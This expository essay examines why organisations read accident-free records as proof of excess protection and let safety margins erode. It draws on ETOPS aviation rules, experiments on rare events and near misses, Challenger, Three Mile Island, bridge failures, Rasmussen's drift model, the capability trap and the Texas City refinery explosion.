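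The FAA also required new protection in exchange. An aircraft needed at least three independent electrical generators and a system that could suppress a cargo fire for the flight to a diversion airport, plus 15 minutes. Airlines had to monitor their engines more closely, and normally had to operate for a year under the 120-minute limit before moving up to 180. The FAA kept monitoring engine shutdown rates worldwide and could withdraw its approval.

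According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before 1985 the FAA had thought 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours was the best the industry could achieve, but the rate fell to 0.01 or lower. The FAA gave much of the credit to the design and maintenance it had required for these flights.

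Even for an event as frequent as an engine shutdown, a single airline's record can be too short to show whether its rate is acceptable. The FAA gave the example of an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day. In a year, it would accumulate 730,000 engine-hours and could have seven shutdowns while staying below the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten such aircraft would exceed the limit after one shutdown and stay over it for a year. The FAA therefore promised not to withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. A small airline's record can also make its engines look more reliable than they are. If the ten-aircraft airline's engines were shutting down at twice the limit, it would still have about a 23% chance of a year without a shutdown.

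The calculation holds only if the engines fail independently, and sometimes they don't. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed without power in North America because it had taken off with too little fuel. In 2001 another landed without power after a fuel leak over the eastern Atlantic that the crew hadn't noticed. The FAA called both landings extremely lucky and responded by requiring a low-fuel warning early enough for the pilot to reach an airport. Data on single-engine shutdowns, however extensive, could not have shown how likely these events were.

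In 1994 the FAA set conditions under which Boeing's new 777 could be approved to fly up to 180 minutes from an alternate airport without a long service record (Federal Register, 2003). The manufacturer has to show that its new aircraft is free of the design flaws that caused trouble in earlier ones, and has to put the aircraft through demanding tests on the ground and in the air. The FAA still relied on experience, but much of it came from other aircraft.

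When the FAA proposed extending some of these rules to airliners with three or four engines, operators and manufacturers objected that 35 years of experience had shown they were unnecessary. The FAA replied that conditions had changed. Airlines were flying more often over the Arctic and other remote areas, and the American military had abandoned Pacific airfields that airliners could once have used in an emergency. A Boeing study had also found that a four-engine airliner that lost cabin pressure in the middle part of a 16-hour flight would not have enough fuel to descend to 10,000 feet and reach either end of its route.

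The FAA applied most of the rules to passenger flights more than 180 minutes from an airport. It left out the special engine maintenance because it accepted that these aircraft had sufficiently reliable engines and more of them than they needed. It also exempted cargo flights from nearly all the rules because it couldn't justify the cost.

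## Why quiet years are read as proof of excess

Ten accident-free years should barely change anyone's mind about the standby crew. Yet people who run hazardous technology often take a quiet record as evidence that they have more protection than they need. Operators and manufacturers, for example, argued that 35 years of experience had made the new rules for four-engine airliners unnecessary. This happens partly because of how individuals learn about rare events. Organisations make it worse by counting close calls as successes and treating the resulting confidence as a reason to cut.

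### Rare events in choices from experience

A manager can learn about a risk by reading an engineer's estimate, or by running the plant and watching what happens. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether the two lead to the same choices. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of gambles. Half read the payoffs and the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome from a hidden gamble. They could click for free as often as they liked before choosing a button for a single draw that counted. Each version of each problem went to 25 students, and the payoffs were in points worth only two cents each.

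In two of the six problems, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble that might lose more. The gamble lost 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss was slightly better.

| Choice | Paid 3 after reading the odds | Paid 3 after clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain, or take an 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |

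The first problem resembles the decision about the standby crew. Most students who read the odds paid for protection, but most who learned them by clicking did not.

The main reason is that the students didn't click much. Across all six problems, the median was 15 clicks, split about evenly between the two buttons. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has about a 48% chance of never seeing that loss. In the first problem, 12 students saw the 32-point loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, only six took it. Similarly, a manager who spends five years at the plant after the standby crew leaves has a 95% chance of never seeing an accident.

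Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A manager who has lived through an accident might therefore give that accident less weight after a quiet spell.

In the second problem, where losses were common, experience made students *more* willing to pay. Learning from experience seems to lead people to act on what usually happens, rather than making them reckless in general. If managers behave the same way, protection against cut hands should be easier to fund than protection against explosions.

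Dozens of later experiments used the same design. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On average, choices differed by 9.7 percentage points between people who read the odds and people who sampled, in the expected direction but far less than in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and in those problems it grew as the rare event became rarer. It nearly vanished when both options were risky, although a second measure still showed a reduced gap. Paying people according to their choices made no difference.

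Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. When people chose when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Some of the gap remained even when the samples matched the true odds, but much of it came from missing information rather than faulty reasoning. A manager who has never seen an explosion might therefore choose better after reading other plants' records.

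The effect is weakest when both options are risky, and keeping the standby crew is risky too, because the plant could still have an accident. But more than half of the choices between two risky options came from just two studies, and a manager might still think of a well-protected plant as the safe option.

Managers usually have both an estimate of the risk and some experience of it, and the experience can outweigh the estimate. In one repeated task, people chose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to accept the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they switched to the gamble. Similarly, a board persuaded by an engineer's report in January may give it much less weight by the next budget.

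People can also stop using safety devices they already own when nothing goes wrong. In *The Effect of Experience on Using a Safety Device*, Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006) studied car radios in Israel with a front panel that drivers could remove to deter thieves. Drivers became less likely to remove the panel over time. They had bought the radio because of what they had heard about theft, but they decided every evening whether to remove the panel, and on nearly every evening nobody broke in. Some drivers may have correctly learned that their street was safe. A paper mill could similarly lose the protection of its second feedwater pump by keeping the pump in its accounts but skipping the monthly test.

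### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they could supply the experience that quiet years don't, but only if people recognise them as partial failures. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that people usually count near misses as successes.

In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and aerospace contractors assessed a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went perfectly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft kept transmitting because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but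 participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the perfect mission, and lower after the loss.

Dillon and Tinsley then had people operate a simulated Mars rover. The participants learned that a severe storm was very likely, and that driving through it carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel damage. One group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

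Both groups said they accepted the 40% figure, but those who knew about the earlier safe drives were more comfortable with that risk. Someone who heard of three safe drives might reasonably doubt the figure instead and suspect that the true risk was lower, because three drives that each carried a 40% risk would all end safely only about 22% of the time.

People don't always find near misses reassuring. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes from a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). Its scenarios were about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as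 a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

*Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from the American industrial hygienists' association (AIHA), explains the researchers' terms for these two readings. In a "resilient" near miss, good work prevented the accident, and in a "vulnerable" one only luck did. The same event can often be read either way. Suppose the water in the mill's boiler runs low and an operator passing the gauge notices in time. The manager might conclude that the mill has alert staff, or that it nearly lost the boiler because nobody was assigned to watch the gauge.

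Harmless near misses reduce caution more than alarming ones increase it. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared people who read about a harmless near miss, people who read about one with obvious signs of danger, and people who read about none. Those who read about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves against a hurricane than those who read about none, while those who read about the alarming one were about as cautious. The harmless near miss also made people more optimistic in general but didn't change their appetite for risk. If the same holds in a plant, near misses will on balance weaken support for protection unless the alarming ones greatly outnumber the rest or have stronger effects than they did in the experiment.

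Expertise may not help much. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less insurance after a near miss, just as members of the public did.

Most of these experiments come from the same small group of researchers and use imaginary storms and spacecraft, so AIHA's article goes too far in calling the research "unequivocal". In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, and Dow and Cutter found no sign that people there had stopped heeding warnings when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. However, people who evacuate before a storm that misses them have had a false alarm, which is a little different from staying put and coming to no harm.

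The best evidence about organisations comes from airlines. In research publicised by Georgetown University, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined American carriers' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, including other companies' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. A reporting scheme like the one Nelson Repenning recommends would therefore help most if someone also worked out how each event could have ended.

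### Fine-tuning and Challenger

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, explained how repeated success could lead an organisation to cut its safety margins. Engineers build in a margin because they can't be sure what a system will have to withstand. Managers want to save money and time, and after the system has worked repeatedly they begin to see the margin as surplus. They trim it, the system still works, and they take this as a reason to trim a little more. Each adjustment lowers the chance of success. Starbuck and Milliken called this process *fine-tuning* and argued that it continues until something serious fails.

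Fine-tuning depends on how people interpret a run of successes. The run might leave the odds of another success unchanged, as with a fair coin. It might lower them by making people complacent. Or it might show that the organisation is good at its job, so that the odds are better than anyone had thought. Fine-tuning is most dangerous when managers take success as a sign of competence while it is actually making people complacent and failure more likely.

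*Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) describes how planners of the Apollo programme calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely from the Moon. NASA responded with an intense effort to reduce risk, which it redoubled after a launch pad fire killed three astronauts. No Apollo astronaut died in space. The calculations then looked absurdly pessimistic, even though they had helped prompt the effort that prevented the predicted deaths.

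NASA had stopped making such calculations during Apollo, because its administrator feared that the numbers would do "irreparable harm" if they became public. It then designed the shuttle without the crew escape and launch abort systems of earlier spacecraft. Jones blames overconfidence, but also notes that leaving them out saved weight and money, which helped NASA sell the shuttle to Congress. It is hard to tell how much of the decision came from Apollo's success and how much from a tight budget.

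The shuttle's early flights had a more direct effect. After the fourth, NASA declared the vehicle "operational", meaning the test period was over. Four safe flights can rule out only a loss rate above about 53%. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the Challenger decision in NASA's archives, writes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that the label made developmental testing impossible. Engineers whose data showed a part was safe to fly could not interrupt the schedule to find out why it was behaving as it did.

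One such part was the O-ring, a rubber seal in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When hot gas eroded some of them, the group responsible for the boosters analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, then accepted more on later flights. After a fix, several flights would pass without trouble, which seemed to confirm that it had worked. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, but even this reassured the group, because a new procedure for positioning the rings had made erosion more likely and the damage matched their predictions. They also believed a second ring would hold if the first failed. In January 1986, on a morning much colder than that of any previous launch, a joint leaked and Challenger broke up.

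The flights before Challenger seemed quiet because every crew came home, but anyone who examined the boosters could see a series of near misses. The group read these as evidence of resilience.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, attacked this reasoning in an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. By the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also objected to the argument that a risk was acceptable because earlier flights had survived it, which he compared to a Russian roulette player taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

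The comparison works best if everyone knows that the revolver is loaded. After a harmless click, the chance of dying on the next pull stays at one in six if the player spins the cylinder again and rises to one in five if not. If nobody knew whether the gun was loaded, the click would be weak evidence that it wasn't. Safe flights are similarly weak evidence of safety, but the eroded rings were also evidence that the engineers did not understand the joint.

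Feynman's best example was NASA's claim that a ring had a safety factor of three because, on one flight, gas had eroded it to only a third of the depth at which tests showed it would fail. He compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so it has no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. NASA treated the margin left on past flights as the margin for future ones, but nobody knew what controlled the depth of the erosion, and the next flight could have gone deeper.

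Vaughan gives a more forgiving account of the people involved. The engineers who opposed the launch the night before the accident had in earlier years repeatedly recommended flying despite ring damage. That night, some engineers still favoured launching, and nearly all agreed that the argument for delay was poorly made. She found no evidence that managers had broken NASA's launch rules, and concluded that the disaster was a "mistake, not misconduct". Her findings do not fit well with Starbuck and Milliken's emphasis on the different goals of engineers and managers, because both groups had moved the limit together. They also suggest that more cautious managers would not have been enough to prevent the accident. Seventeen years later, the board that investigated the loss of Columbia still listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among NASA's faults.

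Starbuck and Milliken's claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure is harder to accept, because researchers who work backwards from disasters miss organisations that trimmed a margin and stopped. The FAA's gradual extension of how far twin-engine airliners could fly from an airport resembles fine-tuning, but the FAA had data on engine shutdowns and tightened its standard at each stage. NASA had plenty of data too, on O-ring erosion, but it loosened its standard as the data got worse.

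### Beliefs before Three Mile Island

Confidence can also stop an organisation from adding protection it lacks. In March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The Kemeny Commission, appointed by President Carter, reported that after years without evidence of harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". It thought this explained why the industry and its regulator had not taken many of the steps that could have prevented the accident.

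American commercial reactors had by then run for only a few hundred reactor-years. Even 500 reactor-years without a serious accident would have ruled out only rates above about one in 170 reactor-years, a rate that would be alarming in a country with dozens of reactors.

The industry had also had a near miss in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. The reactor came to no harm because it was running at only 9% of full power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that the outcome could have been serious at higher power, and he wanted the company to send operators clearer instructions. It still had not done so when the accident at Three Mile Island began thirteen months after his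 warning.

The Commission explained these attitudes after the event, and nobody had measured them beforehand. The engineer's warning also seems to have stalled between departments, which can happen even in a company that worries a great deal about safety. Still, people who regarded a melted core as a real possibility would probably have made sure somebody answered it. Clearer instructions would have cost very little, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the delay.

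### A thirty-year cycle of bridge failures

Fine-tuning might also happen across a whole profession, over a period longer than most careers. In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, Sibly and Walker (1977) noticed that major bridge failures had occurred about 30 years apart.

| Year | Bridge | Type | Years since the previous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Trussed iron girder | – |
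| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron truss | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | 30 |

One explanation for bridge failures is that engineers treat a new type of bridge with great care at first. As it succeeds, their successors make it longer, lighter or cheaper, until an effect that was negligible in the early bridges becomes large enough to destroy one. By then the engineers who knew why the first designs were so cautious may have retired.

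The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this description. An early plan called for stiffening trusses 25 feet deep beneath the roadway. The consulting engineer Leon Moisseiff replaced them with girders eight feet deep, which made the bridge cheaper and more elegant. Its main span was 350 times as long as the girders were deep, compared with 168 times for the Golden Gate Bridge. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the 19th century, but designers in the 1930s treated it mainly as a steady sideways push. Four months after the bridge opened, it twisted in the wind until it collapsed.

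The Quebec Bridge is a less clear example. Its designers increased the main span from 1,600 feet to 1,800 but did not properly recalculate the weight of the steel. Past success may have made them careless, but a calculation error that large can also ruin a cautious design.

The regular timing could partly reflect how Sibly and Walker selected the failures. If we fix the first and last dates and scatter the other three at random over the 123 years between them, the chance that all four gaps fall between 28 and 33 years is about 1 in 4,000, but that assumes Sibly and Walker had no choice about which failures to include. Many other bridges fell in those years, including a suspension bridge at Angers in France in 1850, a railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, in 1876 and the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River in 1967. With 30 other failures to choose from, scattered at random, we should expect about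 one set of three to fit this well. Sibly and Walker chose failures of fairly new designs, but deciding which designs count as new takes some judgement.

There is also no obvious reason why different types of bridge should fail in turn. If each type fails about 30 years after its introduction, the date of a suspension bridge failure should depend on the history of suspension bridges, not on when a cantilever last collapsed. Engineers retire every year, so the usual explanation, that 30 years is roughly a generation of engineers, does not obviously explain why failures would be 30 years apart.

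A prediction tests the pattern more fairly than a list of past cases. The engineer and historian Henry Petroski extended the pattern to about 2000 and suggested that the next bridge to fail might be cable-stayed, with a deck hung from cables running straight to its towers. In June 2000 London's new Millennium Bridge swayed so much under its first crowds that it closed after two days. The designers had overlooked how pedestrians fall into step with a swaying deck, the kind of neglected effect Sibly and Walker had in mind. But the bridge was a suspension footbridge, it did not collapse, and nobody was seriously hurt.

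Researchers could test the mechanism without relying on the timing of failures by following every large bridge of a given type, recording how far each design departed from earlier ones, and comparing the failure rates of bold and cautious designs. They would have to include bold designs that survived, such as the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge in New York. It opened a year before Tacoma Narrows with similarly shallow girders and also moved in the wind, but its engineers stiffened it and it is still in use.

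## How small cuts add up to a lost margin

In fine-tuning, somebody sees a safety margin and decides to trim it. A margin can also disappear without anyone deciding to trim it, when several people each make a small change for a good reason and none of them sees the combined effect. Safety scientists call this gradual movement toward unsafe operation *drift*.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The best-known model of drift comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society*, in which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the organisation loses too much money to continue. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, people can't keep up with the work. Beyond the boundary of acceptable performance, they may lose control of the hazard and have an accident.

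Managers move operations away from economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost. Workers move them away from excessive workload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both groups also move operations closer to an accident, though nobody wants that.

People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. Suppose two operators at the paper mill have to test the second feedwater pump together every month. One month one of them is ill, so the other does the test alone. It goes well, and testing this way frees an operator for an hour, so the crew does it again. Another operator might try checking the gauges twice as often, but that is more work and the habit doesn't last. The variation is random, but people tend to keep the changes that save time or money.

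Safety campaigns push against the pressure toward cheaper and easier work. Rasmussen thought they could maintain the margin, but only while they continued, because that pressure never stops. He also doubted that widening the margin would help much, since people adapt to it. He gave the examples of radar and anti-lock brakes. A captain with radar may sail faster in fog.

Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it, which he suggested might be safer than demanding a large margin that wears away unpredictably. That is plausible for the water level in a boiler, because an operator can watch the gauge and learn how fast the level falls. This approach is less useful for the plant that cut its standby crew, because the risk there rose without crossing any boundary that someone could have marked.

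Rasmussen argued that court reports on Bhopal, Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, an English chemical works, showed organisations migrating toward an accident under competitive pressure to cut costs. Chernobyl is an odd example because the Soviet state ran the plant, which had no competitors. Pressure from a ministry to produce more can be as strong as pressure from competition, but that means competition isn't essential to the explanation. Rasmussen also didn't measure any organisation's migration over time.

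The model sets no standard for how close to the boundary an organisation *should* work. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), which applied the model to hospitals, called it "descriptive rather than normative".

### Zeebrugge and the view from each department

Rasmussen's main example was the Herald of Free Enterprise, the ferry lost off Zeebrugge. He diagrammed the decisions that came together in the accident. The ferry was less stable because the shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and there were too many passengers aboard. Operations managers had transferred the Herald to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change how they docked. The managers were also putting the crew under time pressure, and the crew had adopted unsafe rules of thumb.

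After the accident, an investigator could easily trace how these decisions combined. But the people who made them worked in separate departments or companies, and each was trying to do their own job cheaply. A manager planning the timetable would have had little reason to think about the weight of the trucks.

Several layers of protection make the combined effect of small cuts harder to see. If somebody weakens one layer, the others still prevent the accident, so nothing visible happens. Whether a shortcut is safe therefore depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other layers. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time when the pressure to cut costs dominates.

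This can happen even if everyone weighs costs and benefits carefully. Suppose the water in the mill's boiler runs low ten times a year. Four departments each run one defence, and any one defence can prevent an explosion. Each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, so all four fail together one time in 10,000. The mill should expect an explosion about once in 1,000 years, which would do $50 million of harm. Now suppose each department finds a cut that saves $100,000 a year but makes its defence fail one time in five.

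| Departments that have made the cut | Average time between explosions | Yearly harm added by the latest cut | Yearly saving from the latest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 years | – | – |
| One | 500 years | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Two | 250 years | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Three | 125 years | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Four | about 63 years | $400,000 | $100,000 |

Each department assumes that the other three defences still work as designed, so it calculates that its own cut will save $100,000 a year and add an average of $50,000 of harm. Together, the four cuts save $400,000 a year but add $750,000 of harm. A manager who could see all four defences would have stopped after the first cut, or at the latest after the second, which only breaks even.

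The departments would get little warning, because each would see its own defence fail about twice a year instead of once, and another defence would almost always catch the problem. The real risk could also be higher than the table shows, because if all four departments are short of staff, their defences may fail on the same night for the same reason.

Rasmussen went further and argued that if some extra safety measure had prevented the final error in such an accident, another error would very likely have caused an accident later. That is too strong as a general claim, because even after all four cuts the mill would run for 63 years on average before an explosion, and somebody might replace the boiler or restore a defence in that time.

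### Simulations of drift

Morrison and Wears later turned Rasmussen's model into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he had described. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) explains how the simulation works and extends it to shipping companies.

In the simulation, nobody knows where the real safety boundary is until there is an accident, so managers work with an estimate that leaves some room for error. When operations cross the estimated boundary without an accident, managers treat it as a near miss and pull back. But they have also learned that the company can operate there without an accident, so they move the estimate closer to the real boundary. The next time operations reach the same point, managers are less alarmed.

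Morrison and Wears also let the economic boundary move. Once a company has operated more cheaply for a while without an accident, its managers come to expect the lower cost and press harder for savings. Both adjustments reinforce themselves, so the company can keep drifting even if its market doesn't become more competitive.

Nizar and colleagues added the crew's workload to the model. Some shipping companies save money by sailing without a third mate, for example, which leaves the remaining officers with more work and less rest. The officers find shortcuts and may not mention them to the managers, most of whom are on shore. The researchers compared companies whose managers knew about these shortcuts with companies whose managers didn't. They ran each version 100 times for several lengths of time.

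Over 15 simulated years, companies with uninformed managers averaged 13.1 accidents and companies with informed managers averaged 7.8, about 41% fewer. Those with uninformed managers averaged 0.4 accidents in the one-year runs but almost 0.9 a year in the 15-year runs. A company that looked only at its first year would have underestimated its long-run accident rate by more than half.

The 41% isn't an estimate for real ships, because the researchers used made-up units and did only limited checks of the model. The direction of the result is also unsurprising, since they assumed that managers who know about shortcuts respond to them. The simulations do show that drift can happen without anyone being reckless, through ordinary pressure to save money and a habit of treating whatever hasn't yet caused an accident as acceptable.

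### The capability trap

Cuts can also create pressure for more cuts. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT studied this in more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), they called the result the "capability trap".

A factory's output depends on the hours people spend on production and on the factory's *capability*, which includes the condition of its machines and the skills of its staff. Capability declines without upkeep and takes time to rebuild. When output falls short of the target, managers usually ask people to work harder. People can give up breaks and work overtime, but once they have no more hours to give, the extra production time has to come from maintenance, training and improvement.

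Two feedback loops then pull in opposite directions:

- In the *shortcuts* loop, people skip maintenance and output rises, because machines keep running when they would otherwise have stopped for service.
- In the *reinvestment* loop, the neglected machines break down more often, output falls short again, and people skip more maintenance to catch up.

The shortcuts loop takes effect immediately, but the reinvestment loop takes months or years. Repenning and Sterman call the time in between a "grace period". The reinvestment loop can also help a factory, because fewer breakdowns leave mechanics more time to prevent the next ones. But the factory must first shut down working machines for maintenance, so output falls before it rises.

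A model that Repenning built with two other researchers gives an idea of how long the grace period can last. In the simulations by Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014), in *Making the Numbers?*, effort and capability count equally, so that

output is proportional to √(capability × effort spent on production).

Under this formula, the best long-run policy is to spend half of all effort on production and half on capability. Suppose a factory moves from 50% to 70% on production. Output immediately rises by 18%, since √(0.7 ÷ 0.5) is about 1.18. But effort on capability falls from 50% to 30%, so capability slowly declines to 60% of its old level, and output ends up about 8% lower than before the change. If capability takes two years on average to wear away, output stays above its old level for about two and a half years, so a manager who leaves after two years never sees it drop below that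 level.

Managers who stay may still learn the wrong lesson. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who thinks the staff are lazy and demands extra output equivalent to six more hours of work per person each week. Workers find two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by cutting back on training and improvement. The manager sees only the increase in output and credits all six hours to harder work. When output later falls, the obvious explanation to the manager is that the workers are slacking again.

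The chemical company DuPont found in 1991 that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. It had more maintenance workers for its size, and they worked more overtime, because they spent so much of their time on breakdowns. Repenning and Sterman traced this pattern in the chemical industry to cost cutting that began with the 1973 oil crisis. Mechanics have to repair critical equipment when it breaks, so managers with less money cut the work that prevents breakdowns.

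A DuPont team built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game that let employees experience several years of neglected maintenance in a few hours. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. The time between pump failures also improved faster at the plants in the programme. The comparison group makes this better evidence than a single success story, but the plants weren't assigned at random, and those that joined may have had more capable or motivated managers.

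BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, had also cut costs in the 1980s and fallen behind other American refineries. It adopted the same programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and the refinery cut safety incidents and lost hours by a factor of four. One team found a way to stop the refinery from burning off butane. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known how to do it for eight years but had believed they had no time.

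The Lima figures come largely from people who worked on the programme. BP also announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, which gave those who stayed an unusually strong reason to improve it. BP eventually sold it for $215 million.

The trap explains cuts to maintenance and training better than cuts to a pure reserve, such as a standby crew. A worn pump eventually reduces output, so managers get some warning, even if they misread it. A standby crew adds nothing to normal output, so cutting it doesn't create a shortfall that leads to further cuts. But managers also never see a drop in output that might persuade someone to bring the crew back.

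### Why disaster is only occasional

In one survey that Rahmandad and colleagues cite, 78% of senior executives admitted giving up some long-term value to keep their earnings smooth. If short-term cutting does so much harm, most companies should be in serious trouble. But many large studies have found that companies that meet their earnings targets do better than others. Rahmandad and colleagues tried to explain how short-term cutting could be so harmful and these findings still be true.

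They argue that a company's capability has a tipping point. A company well above it can cut maintenance and training in a bad year, keep its revenue steady and rebuild afterwards. In a company below it, revenue is so weak that managers keep moving effort out of upkeep to meet their targets, which weakens revenue further.

Whether the tipping point exists depends on how strongly managers shift effort toward revenue when revenue falls short, which the model represents as γ. If γ is 1 or less, concern for capability outweighs the pressure for revenue, and the company always recovers. If γ is above 1, the company has a tipping point, and a higher γ means a smaller shock can push the company past it.

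In one pair of simulations, γ was 1.5 and the company temporarily lost some of its revenue. After a 25% shock, it cut back on capability, got through the bad period and recovered, but after a 30% shock it responded in the same way and collapsed. Its managers could not have learned from the smaller shock that the slightly larger one would ruin the company.

Managers may learn that cuts are safe, much as they do in fine-tuning. A manager who cuts travel and some training in her first downturn meets her targets and gets the credit. In the next downturn she cuts maintenance too, which moves the company closer to a tipping point she can't see.

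Luck also makes cutting look better than it is. Rahmandad and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each of many combinations of γ and variability in demand. When demand varied a lot and managers focused strongly on revenue, most of the companies failed. A disproportionate share of the survivors had enjoyed long periods of good demand. They had high capability, smooth revenue and above-average returns, so other managers would be tempted to copy them. Researchers who study only surviving companies could make the same mistake.

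The model's disasters are business failures, so applying it to explosions takes an extra step. It also assumes that managers don't change their approach after crossing the tipping point, though some surely would. For accidents, much of the answer is chance. A plant can lose most of its margin and still run for decades without an explosion, as the mill probably would after its four cuts. This makes it harder for managers to learn from their mistakes than in a downward spiral, where they can at least see revenue fall.

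### Texas City

BP acquired its refinery in Texas City, Texas, when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. On 23 March 2005, operators who were restarting one of its units overfilled a tall distillation tower. Hydrocarbons escaped through the relief valves into an old drum that vented straight into the air, and the vapour exploded. Fifteen people died, all of them contract workers in or near temporary office trailers, and about 180 were injured.

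In its final report in 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that BP had set a target in 1999 to cut budgets by 25%, and another 25% target for 2005, although much of the refinery was in disrepair. The refinery's central training staff had shrunk from 28 people to eight. A single control room operator was responsible for three units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Instruments that should have warned him about the level in the tower were faulty. The refinery's owners had also passed up several chances to connect the drum to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely.

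These decisions fit Rasmussen's diagram of Zeebrugge quite well. Different people made them over more than a decade, and most had little visible effect at the time. The trailers were there for maintenance work on a different unit. A trailer near the drum would have been less dangerous if the drum had been connected to a flare, and a faulty level gauge would have mattered less if a second operator had been watching the tower. The refinery's worn equipment, inadequate training and new demand for savings also resemble the capability trap.

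The refinery looked safe because its injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in the site's history, though three workers died there that year. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistakenly taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its *process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, was acceptable. A campaign about handrails and safety glasses can reduce falls and eye injuries without making a distillation tower any less likely to overflow.

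A more recent simulation includes a similar mistake. *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management* describes how a lack of disasters makes both operators and regulators overconfident. In the model, documented in *Supplement S1*, engineers learn from common failures and make them rarer. Everyone then sees less risk overall, regulators trust the operator more, and both accept a smaller capacity to prevent disasters. The plant has become better at avoiding common failures, but that is poor evidence about rare ones.

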